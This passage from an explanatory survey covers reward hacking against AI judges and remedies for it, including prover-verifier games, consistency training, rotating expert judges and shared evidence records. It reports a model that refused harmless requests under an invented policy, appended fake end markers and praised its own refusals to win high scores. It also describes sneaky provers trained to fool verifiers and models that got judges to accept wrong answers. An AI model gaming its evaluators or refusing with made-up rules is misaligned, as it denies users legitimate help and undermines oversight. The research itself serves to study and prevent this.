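When Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from their most successful model, they found the same trick throughout. The model refused a harmless request, cited an invented policy that forbade it, added a false end-of-response marker and then praised its own refusal. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy didn't allow it to write text. The reference judge rated such responses highly, even after the researchers added rules against the trick to the judge's instructions. On a separate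 public benchmark, GPT-4.1, acting as judge, chose this model's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

The training judges had probably picked up the reference judge's weaknesses by learning to imitate its reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that imitation, the scores in training again diverged from the reference judge's scores. A reference judge therefore needs to be both stronger than the training judge and independent of it, and people still have to read some of the answers.

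A judge can do well in tests before training and still be exploited during it. The largest judge that gave scores without reasoning had slightly higher agreement with the reference judge than the smallest successful reasoning judge (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but models trained against the non-reasoning judge learned to exploit it. Fixed tests contain ordinary responses, so they can miss the unusual ones that a judge gets wrong and that models learn to produce in training.

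To check for tailoring, a developer should report results separately for each audience. If correctness improved only in answers to pharmacists, the average across all audiences might still rise.

### Rewarding answers that a weaker judge can check

Developers can also change the reward, for example to favour answers that a weaker judge can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI with school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging whether it was valid.

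The researchers then trained a model, the "prover", to play two roles before a much smaller model, the "verifier". They rewarded the prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but worse at spotting the sneaky ones, although the finding about sneaky solutions came from a pilot study with design flaws.

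The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. A developer who wants answers that office managers can check may therefore have to choose the verifier that stands in for them carefully.

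This training protects a lay judge's ability to find errors, but it reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the 2024 model was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. They avoided nearly all of this loss by having one model, the solver, settle on an answer and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a weak verifier could check it. The combined system got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older method.

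Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator also has to present the wrong answer, so the reader is protected only if the verifier rejects it. Both methods used known answers in training, which limits them to tasks with known answers. The methods could also remove adaptation that is useful to experts. A pharmacist may prefer two technical sentences about kidney function to a full explanation that a layperson can follow.

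### Rewarding the same answer for every reader

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of it on two small open models. The prompts contained hints such as "I believe the answer is B", and each version trained the models to respond as they would have without the hint.

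All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but correct hints lost about as much influence, because a model can satisfy each method's training objective by ignoring the hint. Of the 239 correct hints in the training data, 144 disagreed with the answer the smaller model gave without a hint. A method that used that answer as its target therefore trained the model to reject those correct hints.

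Gupta and colleagues tried targets that accounted for whether a hint was right, but these mostly weakened the whole effect. They point to Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Their models continued to benefit from correct hints.

The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. A developer who trains with "I'm a pharmacist" at the start of a message should therefore also test with it at the end.

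The study tested prompts that suggested an answer, but not prompts that stated the reader's credentials. Consistency training should suit prompts that differ only in the reader's stated expertise better than prompts that also include the reader's opinion, because an expert's opinion is evidence about the right answer and a credential alone is not.

It could still go wrong in two ways. If the developer rewards identical wording, the office manager would no longer get a plain-language answer. Rewarding only the same verdict and material claims would avoid this, much as the factual floor in the smoking audit fixed the content but not the style. The developer could also choose a poor target answer. If the answer to a reader who states no profession leaves out the diuretic warning, training every other answer to match it would remove the warning for pharmacists too.

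### Rotating judges of different expertise

None of these experiments rotated lay and expert judges during training. The closest evidence is from Zhou, who rewarded a model only when three judges from different companies all accepted its answer. By the end of training, all three accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%, and accuracy had not changed. A fourth judge, kept out of training, also accepted wrong answers more often. Using several judges doesn't help if they share a weakness, so any benefit from rotating lay and expert judges has to come from differences in their knowledge.

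If pharmacists grade only the answers written for pharmacists, rotating judges rewards the tailoring it is meant to prevent. Pharmacists also have to grade some of the answers written for office managers, and the assistant must not be able to tell which ones. In the invented example at the start of this section, including the diuretic warning earns more approval than omitting it once pharmacists grade more than one in six of the answers written for office managers. The fraction depends on the approval rates, but experts may not have to grade every answer.

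Rotation of this kind protects content whose absence only experts would notice. Its main risk is that pharmacists may mark down a simplification that helps the intended reader. They should therefore apply the expert-defence test and ask what the intended reader would get wrong.

### Putting one body of evidence behind every version

A system can also settle the content before it adapts the explanation. The system by Musicco and colleagues did this by checking each draft against a fixed record. Kim and Lee took a similar approach, in which a solver fixes the answer before a trained translator rewrites it, but they checked only that the final answer stayed the same.

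Zhu and colleagues add safeguards to their version of this design. Each explanation identifies its simplifications and gives the reader a way to reach the supporting material or a relevant expert. When a claim or its evidence changes, someone reviews every version that depends on it. For example, if a new study changed the estimate of the kidney risk, the reviewer would update the office manager's version.

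A shared record leaves the most room for useful adaptation of all these remedies, because wording, order and depth can all vary. It protects the verdict and the material claims, provided the checker can recognise them in plain language. But a mistake in the record reaches every reader, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation and crowd out others. They suggest keeping independent accounts where a claim needs adversarial scrutiny. The record also has to accept new facts from the reader. If the office manager mentions halfway through that the mother has stopped taking her water tablet, the advice may need to change for a reason unrelated to expertise.

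Zhu and colleagues illustrated the proposed design with hypothetical cases and did not measure its effect on readers. A shared record also does not remove the incentive to tailor. If lay approval still determines the reward, the assistant can keep every claim in the record and learn to bury the diuretic warning in the last sentence. The developer would instead have to reward each version for how well its readers tell right answers from wrong ones, which requires known answers or independent experts for at least some of the questions.
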